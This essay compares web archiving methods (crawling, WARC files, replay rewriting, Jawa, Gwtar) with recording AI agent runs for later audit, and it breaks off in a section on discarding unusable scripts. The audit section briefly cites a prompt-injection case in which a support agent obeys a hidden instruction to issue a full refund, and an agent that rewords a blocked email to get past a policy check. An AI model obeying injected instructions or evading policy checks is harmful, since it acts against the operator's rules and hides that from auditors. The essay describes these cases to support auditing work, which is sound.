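# Web archiving as a model for recording AI systems for audit, and the limits of self-contained records

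## What do a modern web page and a deployed AI system have in common?

Web archiving means saving copies of web pages so that people can open them after the originals have changed or gone. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, does this through its Wayback Machine, and institutions such as the Library of Congress run their own archives. Readers use the copies to follow dead links, researchers use them to study how the web changes, and lawyers have used them as evidence in court. A copy is good evidence only if it shows what the original showed. Modern pages are hard to copy accurately because much of what appears on the screen arrives after the page's first file, when code requests it as the page loads.

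People who check the decisions of AI systems face a similar task. A company that uses an AI system to answer customers may have to explain, months later, how the system arrived at a particular answer. That answer depended on documents, search results and database records that the system fetched at the time, and on a model that its supplier may since have replaced. Web archivists aim for a copy that runs without fetching anything from the original server. Few published works examine whether anyone could make such a copy of an AI system's work, so the comparison has to draw on two literatures that developed separately, one on web archiving and one on logging and auditing AI.

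### How a browser builds a page

When a reader types an address or clicks a link, the browser first sends one request to the server that holds the page. The server usually replies with a file of HTML, the markup language that describes a page's text and structure. MDN's *Populating the page*, a guide for web developers, gives a sample file of under twenty lines that contains a heading, a sentence with a link, and the addresses of a stylesheet, an image and two scripts. The browser requests each of those four files separately, and only when it finds the address in the HTML. Someone who saved only the server's first reply would still need to get the four files from somebody else's server.

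As the files arrive, the browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements called the DOM (document object model) and the stylesheets into a tree of display rules. It combines the two trees, works out the size and position of every visible element, and paints the result. The scripts, which are programs written in JavaScript, run inside the browser during this process and often long after it. They can add, change or delete elements, and the browser then has to lay out and paint the affected parts again.

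Scripts can also make requests of their own. *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages* (Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha, 2026) gives an example of a script that requests a small data file, takes an address from the reply and sends the browser there. That address appears only in the server's reply, not in the page's HTML or the script, and the reply could be different tomorrow. On the website of the Smithsonian's postal museum, a script fills in the image addresses only after the rest of the page has loaded. Other pages load some content only when the reader hovers or clicks, and some scripts construct addresses that differ from one visit to the next. A page with an image carousel keeps changing, so it is never finished and ready to copy. For these reasons, archives now save a page by opening it in a real browser.

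### How an AI system builds an answer

The AI systems in question are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a Claude token is roughly 3.5 English characters. The weights are the numerical parameters that define the model's behaviour and, in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), "capture what the model has learned". To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one. The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is.

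Engineers call the ordinary code around the model the scaffold or harness. According to *SIA* (2026), it includes a system prompt (fixed text that goes in front of every model call), logic that carries out the model's tool calls, and logic that extracts a usable answer from its output. Many systems also use retrieval, in which the scaffold searches a document store or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input.

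*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software assembles a prompt, meaning all the text the model will receive, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, open a file or query an outside service. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a final message. A system that works this way is an agent, and one complete execution of a task, including every model call and tool call, is a run, which may contain hundreds of tool calls.

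Very little of the prompt comes from the user. Before the user's message, Codex inserts a description of the file permissions, any instructions it finds in several configuration files, and the name of its working folder. OpenAI's server then puts three more items before these: a system message, whose content the server controls, and a list of tools and a set of instructions, which Codex supplies. The server returns the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block, which Codex sends back with the next call for the server to decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces its history with a shorter list that contains another encrypted item. A user who logged every byte that entered and left the machine would still lack part of what the model received. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes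 the same difficulty in agents generally: instructions come from the task, the scaffold and the model's provider, and the full input can be hard to reconstruct where the boundaries between these are unclear.

### What a saved output leaves out

A modern web page and a deployed AI system both depend on material that arrives from elsewhere while they run, and earlier material determines later requests. A page's script finds an address in a data file and fetches what is there, just as a model receives a customer's record and produces a tool call for the contract it mentions. Nobody can list those requests in advance from the starting input alone. The outside material can also change between runs. One of the tools in Bolin's sample configuration fetches a weather forecast, so a user who asked the same model the same question on two different days could get different answers just because the forecast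 had changed.

Keeping only the output therefore loses what produced it. A screenshot preserves the price on a page but not the server reply that supplied it. Keeping only the first input doesn't solve this, because loading the old HTML or submitting the old question again triggers new requests that return current material.

The Internet Archive already saves the output of AI systems. *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (Graham, 2026) describes a project that puts questions to many chatbots on a schedule and records the prompts and responses in the Wayback Machine. The collection can establish that a chatbot gave a certain answer on a certain date. But it holds only the visible exchange, which normally excludes the chatbot's system prompt and the full text of the documents behind its answer. Kirgis and colleagues object on similar grounds to tests of AI agents that report only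 pass or fail. An agent that repairs a software bug earns the same score whether it worked out the fault or found the finished repair in the project's version history.

One large difference is that an archive can save the scripts that assemble a web page, because they run in the reader's browser, but it cannot save a hosted model, which stays on its provider's computers. Users send the model text and receive text back, but they never receive its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) contrasts such closed models with open-weight models, whose publishers release the complete weights and enough code to run them. A company that uses an open-weight model can store it with the rest of the system. A hosted model is probably more like a web server than a page's script. Web servers also run code that archives never receive, and Zhu and colleagues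 point out that features that depend on this code, such as logins and live chat, do not work on archived pages.

### What an auditor may ask

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this general sense and proposes audits of whole companies. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the actions of a deployed agent, where auditing means reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. An auditor investigating why an insurer's assistant rejected a claim eight months ago is doing this narrower kind of audit.

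Such an auditor may ask what happened, why it happened, and what would have happened otherwise. (Nian and colleagues divide the ground differently: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.)

A good enough record can settle what happened, but that standard is hard to meet. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked, a second attempt with altered wording, and a human's approval of that attempt. Nobody can tell from such a log whether the email was ordinary or got around the policy.

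The reasons for an action are harder to record than the action itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, and it counts "the influence of retrieved information on decisions" among the traces. A log can store the retrieved document and the decision, but it does not contain the causal link between them.

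In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The transcript shows the refund call, but that call only carried out a decision made in the previous step. A common shortcut is to have another language model read the transcript and pick the step at fault. Shah cites a success rate of about 14% for this method on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, though newer models may well do better.

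Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who reads a finished transcript, however carefully, cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. Better judges would not solve this problem. They cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave models wrong claims in mathematical and logical reasoning. The experimenters kept each claim byte-for-byte identical and changed only whether it appeared to come from the model's own earlier thinking or from a user, a tool or a memory store. Changing the source raised the models' rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. Few people reading a transcript would have identified the source label as what mattered.

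Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that a claim of the form "the agent did this because of that" must be tested by restoring the run at the point in question, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agent continue. Shah's related method keeps the steps before the suspect decision, draws that decision again from the same model many times, and measures how often the run still ends badly. Shah has validated it only on small artificial cases with a known cause, so its accuracy on real agents has not been shown. The reasoning behind these tests still applies when the model made the choice, because an auditor who asks why is also asking what would have happened otherwise. If ordinary code made the choice, such as a rule in the scaffold that blocks payments above a limit, the auditor can usually just read the code.

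### Saved output, replay and re-execution

Writers on AI agents use the word "replay" for several operations, and the differences determine which questions an auditor can answer from a record. Saving the output means keeping only the final answer. Replaying a saved page or run means running or displaying it later with saved responses in place of live ones. A web archive supplies the stored copy of an image when the browser requests it, and a recorder supplies the stored reply when the scaffold's code reaches a model call, so the model itself does not run. For example, the software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) computes a short fingerprint of each request, looks for a recorded request with the same fingerprint, and returns the response saved with it.

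Re-execution means running the model again on the saved inputs, which produces a new output. Hosted models change over time, and Shah notes that their output can vary between identical requests even at temperature 0. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, therefore calls running an old prompt next month "a new experiment".

An experiment with trading-strategy agents suggests how much is lost when only the output is saved. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) used a language model to audit 44 run records, with the same number of lookups each time. The auditor recovered 27.6% of the required evidence from the final files alone, and 43.2% when it also had the intermediate files in no particular order. No run could be replayed in either case. When the same files were organised by stage and linked to one another, the auditor recovered all the evidence and all 44 runs could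 be replayed. The replay reran the ordinary code for validation and backtesting but reused the model's saved proposal, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would make that proposal again.

Replay also has no stored response for a request that the original run never made, such as a new lookup the agent makes after an auditor removes a document from the input. To test whether something caused the agent's behavior, the auditor has to replay the run up to the point of interest and re-execute it from there.

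A matching answer from re-execution also doesn't mean that the run went the same way. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, which calls re-execution "replay", Khatchadourian (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data-handling cases. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of the cases, but they called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. The 84% may overstate the model's consistency, because the test software entered "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the output. In one case, about a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in quarantine, but only one called the tool for escalating the problem to a human. An auditor who re-executed that case and saw "quarantine" again would not learn whether the original run had tried to alert anyone.

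## How does an archive capture a page that is built while it loads?

A web archive can replay only the responses it saved, so the copy will lack any image or data file that wasn't requested during capture. Archives use crawlers, programs that visit pages and save what the servers return. A conventional crawler reads a page's code without running it, while a browser-based crawler opens the page in a browser and saves whatever the browser receives.

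### Reading the page or running it

Heritrix, which the Internet Archive released in 2004, is the best-known conventional crawler. An archivist gives it a list of starting addresses. It downloads each one, stores the reply, and adds the addresses of links, images and stylesheets to a queue called the frontier, which it works through until the queue is empty. It never runs the page's scripts, but it searches their text for anything that resembles an address. If a script assembles an address from several pieces, Heritrix finds only a fragment, as Brunelle, Weigle and Nelson (2015) explain in *Archiving Deferred Representations Using a Two-Tiered Crawling Approach*.

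On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia blocked access to its articles in protest against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill before the US Congress. Visitors instead saw a splash page loaded by a script. The Internet Archive crawled the site with Heritrix during the protest, but its copy of the main page lacks the splash page. In *Adapting the Hypercube Model to Archive Deferred Representations and Their Descendants*, Brunelle, Weigle and Nelson (2016) regard the protest as lost from the archives.

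A browser-based crawler would probably have caught it. Brozzler, also from the Internet Archive, controls a copy of Chrome, and Browsertrix, from the software group Webrecorder, controls the Brave browser. The browser runs the page's scripts as it would for a reader, and the crawler saves every request and response. Brozzler works with a proxy, a program between the browser and the web that copies the traffic in both directions. Browsertrix did the same until version 1.0, which switched to taking the traffic from the browser itself, according to Webrecorder's *Releases* page. Save Page Now, the Wayback Machine's form for saving a single page, has used Brozzler since a rewrite that the Internet Archive announced in 2019.

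Running a browser takes a great deal of computing time. In their 2015 study, Brunelle and colleagues gave the same 10,000 starting addresses to Heritrix and to PhantomJS, a browser that runs without a window. Heritrix processed 2.065 addresses a second and PhantomJS 0.170, about a twelfth as many, partly because Heritrix worked on many addresses in parallel and PhantomJS did not. PhantomJS discovered 531,484 addresses, 1.75 times as many as Heritrix's 302,961. That ratio probably overstates the browser's advantage, since 53% of the addresses in one of its crawls were duplicates once the researchers cut off everything after the file name. On a blog called Truth in Shredding, PhantomJS found an advertisement and a video that scripts had loaded, both of which Heritrix missed. Neither found a frame with a profile picture, which PhantomJS may have missed because it stopped recording when the main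 page finished loading.

More recent figures support this. In *Sprinter*, Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) crawled 10,000 pages from 100 sites and found that a conventional crawler missed 32% of the bytes on the median page. Their Chrome crawler fetched those bytes but crawled only 12% as many pages per second. The conventional crawler also downloaded a lot that Chrome did not, such as the same photograph in several sizes, because it could not determine which size the page would use.

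Brunelle and colleagues proposed to use the browser only where it was needed. Heritrix would fetch every page, a classifier would predict from the HTML whether scripts would load more material, and PhantomJS would revisit the pages that needed it. The classifier was right 79% of the time. In a simulated crawl that divided the 10,000 addresses between the two programs, the job took 133 hours, against 686 for PhantomJS alone and 48 for Heritrix alone. It found 399,202 addresses, about 1.45 times Heritrix's total. (The paper's abstract gives 1.8, but that ratio fits only the pages that went to PhantomJS.)

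### What archives use now

Archives divide the work in a similar way, though people usually decide which sites get the browser. Archives still use Heritrix for very large crawls. Several European national libraries share NetarchiveSuite, a system built around Heritrix. The minutes of NetarchiveSuite's *2026-01-13 Statusmeeting* (2026) report that the French national library's 2025 crawl archived nearly 3 billion addresses in five and a half weeks. That is roughly 900 a second. At the same meeting, the Danish web archive said it wanted Browsertrix in regular production for dynamic content. The University of North Texas uses Heritrix for broad crawls and Browsertrix for complex sites, according to UNT Libraries' *Software and Processes*.

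Social media has pushed archives towards using browsers. The UK Web Archive uses Browsertrix to collect social media for its election collections. One of its curators writes in Byrne (2026), *IIPC Web Archiving Conference 2026 report from the UK Web Archive*, that Instagram, TikTok and X now require browser-based methods even for public posts. Bot detection and CAPTCHAs can block even a crawler that runs scripts well, and she writes that they have made large-scale archiving much harder than it was a few years ago.

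An archive may need a browser for only a small share of its captures. *Toward Better Efficiency vs. Fidelity Tradeoffs in Web Archives* estimates that if an archive used a browser for 8.9% of its captures, it could serve about 99% of the remaining pages without any loss of fidelity, compared with 55% without the paper's techniques. The method uses one browser capture of a page to learn which files its scripts request, so that later conventional crawls can fetch those files without running the scripts. It also reuses saved files from other pages and from other captures of the same page, so a served page may combine files from different times.

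### Scrolling, clicking and hovering

Opening a page in a browser still misses some files, because the page requests them only when the reader does something. On Bloomberg's site in 2016, moving the mouse over a menu label fetched the data for a submenu, and moving it over the submenu fetched images and stock prices. Brunelle and colleagues built a crawler that triggered such events and recorded what loaded. It found an average of 38.5 further states per starting page, 70.9% of which it reached by clicking. The Internet Archive was missing 92% of the files that needed one interaction to load and 96% of those that needed two. The crawler ran 38.9 times slower than Heritrix.

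Crawlers now come with "behaviors", small programs that act on the page in place of a reader. Browsertrix can scroll to the bottom, click on elements and play videos, and it has special routines for sites such as Instagram and Facebook. Webrecorder (2025) made it easier for archivists to write their own behaviors. ArchiveWeb.page's *Autopilot Behaviors* guide describes another behavior, which fetches images in sizes that the crawler's screen did not need. Without it, a phone opening the archived page could request a smaller image that the archive never saved.

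When a page loads more content as it is scrolled, someone has to decide when the crawler should stop. Vice Media laid off most of its journalists in February 2024, and rumours spread that it would delete its website. *High Fidelity Web Archiving of News Sites and New Media with Browsertrix* (Walsh, Wilkinson and Kreymer, 2024) describes how Webrecorder tried to save the site. Scrolling past the end of a Vice article loaded another article, so the crawler spent far too long on each page. The developers changed it to stop scrolling once the address in the browser changed. Using 32 browser windows, the crawler then captured 1.2 million pages in seven and a half days.

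Crawlers can't capture some interactions. Brunelle and colleagues left out forms because a crawler that posted comments would alter the live site, and because a reader can type anything into a text box. So even a careful capture covers only the paths the crawler took. If a reader of the archived page does something the crawler didn't, the page may request a file that the archive doesn't have.

### What goes into the file

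Most archives store their captures as a series of records in WARC (Web ARChive) files, an ISO standard format. A response record holds the address, the time of capture, the headers that the server sent and the content that followed. A request record holds what the crawler sent to get that response. One file may hold records from thousands of pages in the order they arrived, so the archive keeps a separate index that gives the position of the record for each address and capture time.

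A WARC file holds the server's replies, not a picture of the result, so an archive can show old captures better by improving its replay software. The replies take up a lot of storage, especially when a browser does the crawling. WS-DL's *Paper Summary* (2025), from a web-archiving research group, cites a test on 303 pages in which a browser-based crawl took 11.3 times more space.

WACZ (Web Archive Collection Zipped) is Webrecorder's format for packaging WARC files in a ZIP file with their index and a list of the captured pages. Readers open WACZ files with ReplayWeb.page, a viewer that runs in an ordinary browser and can work from a local disk without a server. When a reader chooses a page from the list, the viewer uses the index to load that page's records without reading the whole collection. Browsertrix also adds a digital signature when it creates the file, to help establish where the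 file came from.

### Saving the finished page instead

An archive can also let the page load and save only the result. The simplest version is a screenshot, which preserves the page's appearance at one instant. Menus and links no longer work in it, and if the page has an animation or carousel, the picture depends on when the crawler took it.

MHTML, a format borrowed from email, packs a page's HTML, images and stylesheets into one file. SingleFile, a popular browser tool, makes sure that late-loading images have arrived, then saves the page's current state as one plain HTML file with the images embedded as text. The archive.is service also saves finished pages, but it strips out the scripts. Brunelle and colleagues object that removing the scripts can disable parts of the page and prevents anyone from later studying how the page was meant to behave.

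A finished page has an advantage as evidence because it records what the browser displayed. A WARC file holds the resources from which another browser must rebuild the display, and the rebuilding can go wrong. Some tools keep both kinds of record. Save Page Now can store a screenshot beside the full capture. Browsertrix compares screenshots and text from the original visit with those from the replay, which helps archivists find bad copies.

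### Static, single-file and efficient

Gwern Branwen's *Gwtar* (2026) describes a three-way trade-off between these formats. Branwen, who runs Gwern.net and hosts copies of the pages it links to, wants an archived page to be static, meaning that it contains everything it needs without relying on the original site. It should also be a single file, which is easy to store and share, and efficient, so that a reader downloads only the parts that appear on the screen. Any two of these are easy to combine, but Branwen knew of no existing format that achieved all three.

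| Format | Static | Single file | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser's "save as", HTML only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Browser's "save as", with a folder | Partly | No | Yes |
| MHTML, SingleFile | Yes | Yes | No |
| WARC, WACZ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gwtar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SingleFile's inefficiency is a practical problem. The homepage of a research project on digital painting had 0.6 megabytes of HTML, but its SingleFile copy was 485 megabytes, and every visitor would have to download all of it. The "No" for WARC and WACZ is more debatable, since each can be one file on disk. Branwen marks them down because a reader needs separate, complicated software to open them.

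Gwtar avoids the trade-off with a trick that Branwen's collaborator Said Achmiz found. The file begins with a short HTML header containing a script and a list of the archived files with their sizes. An ordinary tar archive follows, which bundles the page's HTML with all its images, fonts and scripts. When a browser starts to download the file, the header's script calls `window.stop()`, which works like the browser's stop button and halts the download before most of the data arrives. The script then requests only the bytes that hold the page's HTML, using range requests, the HTTP feature that lets browsers resume broken downloads. Gwtar has already replaced the image addresses in that HTML with addresses that always fail. Each time one fails, the script detects the failure and requests that image's bytes from the archive.

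This works on a web server but breaks when someone opens a saved copy from their own disk, because browsers, for security reasons, do not let a local page make the requests that Gwtar needs to load the rest of the file. Branwen accepts this because a one-line command turns the file back into normal HTML and a folder of images. A smaller problem is that Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, removes range requests for HTML files, so Gwern.net has to label its Gwtar files as another type.

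An archived page is usually called self-contained if its file holds every byte of the page and fetches nothing from the original site, but it still needs a viewer. A SingleFile page needs a browser, and a WACZ file needs ReplayWeb.page as well. A Gwtar file needs a browser that runs JavaScript and a server that honours range requests, so a copy on a laptop without such a server doesn't display. Similarly, the stored replies from an AI run can be replayed only with the scaffold code that requested them, or something that behaves like it.

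Old pages can stop working when viewers change. Browsers dropped support for Flash, once the standard format for web animations and games, so Webrecorder's tools include Ruffle, a program that imitates the old Flash player. Webrecorder's *Introducing ArchiveWeb.page* (2021) warns that not all Flash pages will work with it. Newer pages can also fail in older viewers. When Goel and colleagues opened the front pages of 1,000 popular sites in a five-year-old version of Chrome, it failed to fetch 16% of the files that the current version fetched, because it lacked features that the scripts relied on. For its records to last, an archive has to preserve a working viewer too, or choose a format simple enough for someone to write a new viewer.

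### Why archives do not save the browser's memory

An archive could instead save the page as it exists inside the browser, with its scripts paused and ready to continue. A reader would then get both the finished display and the working menus. *Jawa* (Goel, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) considers this design. The archive would need the final HTML, the images and stylesheets it refers to, and the JavaScript heap, the part of memory where scripts keep their data.

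Browsers expose only some of that memory. A crawler can read global variables because they are available to any script on the page. But a JavaScript function can also keep variables that only the functions written inside it can use, in a private area called a closure. For instance, an image carousel might store the number of the current picture in a closure, where the code behind the "next" button can read it but a crawler cannot. If the archive saved everything except that number, the button would appear on the archived page but might do nothing.

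Goel and colleagues examined the event handlers, the code that runs when a reader clicks, hovers or scrolls, on 3,000 archived pages from 300 sites. On 47% of the pages, at least one handler used closure variables. A crawler can recover these variables by rewriting every script before it runs to expose them. This doubled the crawl time for the median page and increased it at least sixfold for the slowest 1% of pages. The Internet Archive crawls about 5,000 pages a second, so even doubling the time would be expensive.

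Archives therefore save the messages and let the scripts rebuild the page's memory at each replay, but the scripts do not always do the same things as they did originally. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) counted the calls that scripts made to the browser's built-in functions on several thousand live pages, then replayed the saved responses and counted again. With WARC files, 54% of the 42,179 counts matched. With a format that logs the scripts' activity during the original visit, 93% matched. Many of the mismatched calls may have made no visible difference, since much of the code on a modern page only measures traffic or serves advertisements.

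## How is an archived page replayed without its original server?

A WARC file stores a page's files as the original servers sent them, so the addresses inside still point to those servers. If an archive sent the files unchanged to a reader's browser, the browser would request the images and scripts from the live web, where some would be missing and others might have changed since the capture. The archive therefore has to make the browser fetch everything from the archive instead. Most archives do this by rewriting the saved page's addresses and scripts so that its requests go to the archive.

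### One short page

Suppose an archive captured a page at `http://example.com/` in 2017. The page contains a photograph and a script like the one from Zhu and colleagues that finds its next address in a data file:

```html
<img src="http://example.com/photo.jpg">
<script>
  fetch("/new-url.json")
    .then(reply => reply.json())
    .then(data => { document.location.href = data.url; });
</script>
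```

The archive replays the page with pywb, an open-source program from Webrecorder that many web archives use. Webrecorder's *Rewriter*, a chapter of the program's manual, gives the form of the address where a reader would find the copy:

`http://localhost:8080/my-coll/2017mp_/http://example.com/`

The URL of a replayed page begins with the archive's own address (`localhost` if the archive runs on the reader's computer) and the name of the collection, followed by the date, a code for the type of file, and the original URL.

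Before it sends the HTML, pywb's server finds the addresses in it and adds the same kind of prefix to each. The photograph's address becomes `http://localhost:8080/my-coll/2017im_/http://example.com/photo.jpg`, so the browser fetches the picture from the archive. This is called static rewriting because the server changes the file's text before the browser runs any of the page's code. The server also rewrites stylesheets and the headers that come with each file, but it doesn't change the picture.

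Headers need rewriting because some redirect the browser to another address. In *Client-side Reconstruction of Composite Mementos Using ServiceWorker*, Alam, Kelly and colleagues (2017) requested unaltered copies of 500 home pages from the Internet Archive. Nineteen of the replies were redirects that gave a path without the site's name. A browser would have looked for that path on the archive's site and found the wrong page or nothing.

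Static rewriting can't handle the script. The address of the script's destination is inside `new-url.json`, and the server can't detect that the script will use that data as an address. It also can't rewrite an address that a script assembles from pieces. Pywb's server leaves addresses in scripts to dynamic rewriting, which happens in the reader's browser as the page runs.

To redirect requests made by the page's own scripts, pywb adds a script called wombat.js that runs before any of them. Wombat.js replaces the browser's `fetch` function with a version that changes the address to point to the archive and then calls the original `fetch`. When the page's script requests `/new-url.json`, the replacement function requests the archive's copy, and the script receives the reply that the crawler saved in 2017.

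The script then assigns the address from that reply to `document.location.href`, which makes the browser leave the page. Wombat.js can't intercept this in the same way, because browsers don't allow a script to replace the built-in `document` object. So pywb's server encloses the page's script in braces and puts an extra line at the top. Simplified, the result looks like this:

```js
{
  let document = substituteFor("document");
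  // the page's own script goes here
}
```

Between the braces, the name `document` now refers to a substitute that behaves like the real object, except that it adds the archive's prefix to any address a script assigns to it. The browser then goes to the archived copy of the destination and never contacts example.com.

Alam and colleagues tested how much the second kind of rewriting matters. They built a small site that requested files in 14 different ways, archived it, and then changed the files on the live site so they could tell old content from new. OpenWayback, an older replay program that rewrites only on the server, handled all nine requests that came from HTML or stylesheets. For all five requests made by scripts, it let the new file load from the live site, a fault known as live leakage. Pywb, which does both kinds of rewriting, returned the archived file all 14 times.

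Real pages are more complicated than a test site. For a master's thesis, Berlin (2018) built a program that generates a browser-side rewriting script, then crawled 577 archived pages from the Wayback Machine with and without that script. The Wayback Machine sends browsers a content security policy, which restricts the servers a page may contact, so the browser blocks most requests that rewriting has missed. With the script, the total number of blocked requests fell by 87.5% and the total number of requests rose by 32.8%. The rise is probably a good sign, since a script that receives its first file can then request others. Some pages that the Wayback Machine had been unable to replay now worked.

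These percentages count requests, so they don't show how many of the 577 pages looked right. They are also old. *To Re-experience the Web* (Berlin, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) reports the same figures as the thesis, but by then developers had built many of the thesis's ideas into wombat.js, which the Wayback Machine also uses.

### Leaving the files unaltered

A proxy can replay a page without changing its addresses or adding braces to its scripts. The reader sets the browser to send every request through the proxy, which looks up the original address in the archive and returns the saved file. If the page's script requests `http://example.com/new-url.json`, it receives the saved copy. Pywb has a proxy mode that works like this.

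Zhu and colleagues explain why public archives can't depend on replay through a proxy. Many readers wouldn't know how to configure one. Those who did would have to accept a security certificate from the archive, because the proxy needs to decrypt the browser's encrypted traffic. Some workplaces forbid such a setup. These obstacles matter less to an organisation that controls both ends of the connection, such as a company that records its own AI agent's traffic.

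A service worker gives some of the benefits of a proxy without any configuration. It is a script that a website installs in the visitor's browser, where it runs in the background and can intercept requests from that site's pages, including requests to other sites. Browser makers introduced service workers so that web applications could work offline. Alam and colleagues realised that an archive could use one to reroute requests instead of rewriting addresses. When an archived page requests an image from its original server, their service worker intercepts the request, gets the page's date from the address that the request came from, and requests the image from about that date from the archive. The service worker passed all 14 of their tests.

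The archive's server also does less work when it sends pages without rewriting them. Alam and colleagues fetched the 500 home pages from the Internet Archive in both forms, which took about 27 minutes for the rewritten versions and 20 for the originals. Part of that difference comes from the banner that the Wayback Machine adds to each page, and network delays could change the difference a good deal.

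Rhizome's *client side replay* (2019), a blog post by Webrecorder's developer, describes a fuller version that moves most of pywb's work into a service worker. An archive built this way needs only file storage, because the reader's browser does the rest. The post also argues that readers would have more reason to trust the result. When the server rewrites a page, outsiders can't tell which parts the archive has changed. If the server instead sends the raw capture and the browser rewrites it with open-source code, anyone can inspect the changes.

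Keeping the capture separate from the replay software also helps to locate faults. When the post appeared, the Wayback Machine couldn't display its copy of CNN's home page from 28 April 2018. However, it also provides unaltered files to anyone who adds a short code to the address. When Webrecorder's developer loaded those files with the service worker, the page displayed better, so the fault was in the replay software and the capture was sound.

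Replay with service workers still requires rewriting, though. Webrecorder uses the same browser-side rewriting code in pywb and in wabac.js, the service-worker software behind ReplayWeb.page. A service worker handles requests, but scripts can also get information from the browser without making a request. For example, a script may check its page's address and behave differently if it isn't `example.com`, so the rewriting code has to override the value the script receives.

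Browsers also don't always follow their own rules for service workers. *Archiving and Replaying Current Web Advertisements* (2025) reports that a bug in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, kept service workers from reaching files inside a type of frame that some advertisements used. As a result, those advertisements didn't appear even though they were in the archive. The researchers worked around the bug by changing the frame's address before the advertisement loaded.

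### Requests that match nothing saved

Even a correctly rewritten request fails if a script generates a different address during replay than it did during capture. WS-DL gives the example of a script that requests `https://www.example.com/?rnd=4734` during capture and `https://www.example.com/?rnd=7765` during replay. The number is random and doesn't change the file, but an archive that looks for an exact match will not find it.

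Random numbers are one source of such non-determinism. Scripts also read the clock and measure how fast the page is running. They check the screen size, browser, operating system and connection type, and load different files depending on the results. Goel and colleagues measured the effect for their archiving system Jawa by loading 3,000 archived pages from 300 sites, first as a desktop computer and then as an iPhone 6. On 72% of the pages, the second load requested at least one address that the first had not. When both loads imitated the same computer, so that only the clock, random numbers and speed measurements could vary, this still happened on 52% of the pages. A single missing script can also keep ten other files from loading, if it is the one that would have requested them.

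The simplest remedy is to accept an approximate match. Goel and colleagues tried two methods. One ignores everything after the question mark in an address, on the grounds that this part usually passes information to the server and doesn't affect which file comes back. The other picks the saved address that needs the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or changes to match the requested one, a measure called the Levenshtein distance. When the device stayed the same, either method eliminated almost all failed requests.

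Unlike exact matching, approximate matching can return the wrong page without any sign of an error, which is worse than a missing page for someone using the copy as evidence. For example, addresses ending in `?page=2` and `?page=3` differ only after the question mark, and an archive that ignored this difference could return the wrong page of results.

A saved reply may need editing even when it correctly matches the request. In an older technique for fetching data, the page generates a name for a function, such as `jQuery123`, and the server sends back a script that calls the function by that name. If the saved reply calls `jQuery456`, the page's function doesn't run, so pywb changes the name in the reply to the one in the new request. Pywb also cuts a video player's list of available resolutions to a single entry, so that the player always makes the same choice.

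Approximate matching fails when the device changes, because a different device often needs different files. The New York Times site loaded a video-player script on phones but not on desktop computers, so a desktop capture contains nothing that resembles it. Jawa saves what the browser reported about itself during capture and gives scripts the same information during replay. A reader's phone then runs the page as though it were the crawler's desktop computer. Goel and colleagues keep all of this information fixed, including details that don't affect addresses, because otherwise one part of a script might set the page up for a desktop computer while another looks for things that only the phone version creates.

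Goel, Zhu and colleagues let the clock and the random numbers vary during replay. *Addressing the Adverse Impacts of JavaScript on Web Archives*, a set of slides on their work, shows an example page that breaks when everything is fixed, including the time. Letting these values vary is safe only if they don't determine which code runs. To check this, the researchers used a tool that explores every route a program could take depending on the clock, random numbers and speed measurements. It needed about 20 minutes per page, so they ran it on a random sample of 300 pages. These values didn't affect which code ran on any of them. The researchers admit there are exceptions, such as a countdown that changes colour as a deadline approaches.

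To test Jawa, the researchers captured the 3,000 pages on a desktop computer and replayed them while emulating an iPhone. With their imitation of the Internet Archive's methods, 7% of requests failed on the median page and 36% on the page at the 95th percentile. With Jawa, both figures fell to zero. The paper reports that over 99% of pages had no failed requests, but the later slides say 95%. Either is a large improvement, though the test compared Jawa with the researchers' own version of the Internet Archive's software, not the software the Archive uses.

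Jawa can reproduce an old browser's screen size but not its security rules. *Web Execution Bundles* points out that until 2015 Chromium loaded scripts over unencrypted connections into otherwise encrypted pages, which newer versions block. A page from 2010 that depended on such a script will therefore fail today even if the archive saved every file and rewrote it correctly, and a historian who counted the failures might think that readers in 2010 had seen them too. The study also found that pages with Cloudflare's bot protection tended to run less code during replay, probably because the scripts could not contact a live server.

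### Discarding code that cannot work

Some of a page's code is useless in an archive because it serves features, such as logins and comments, that need the original server. Scripts still take up a lot of space. On the median home page in Goel and colleagues' sample of 300 sites, JavaScript made up 20% of the bytes in 2000 and 44% in 2020.

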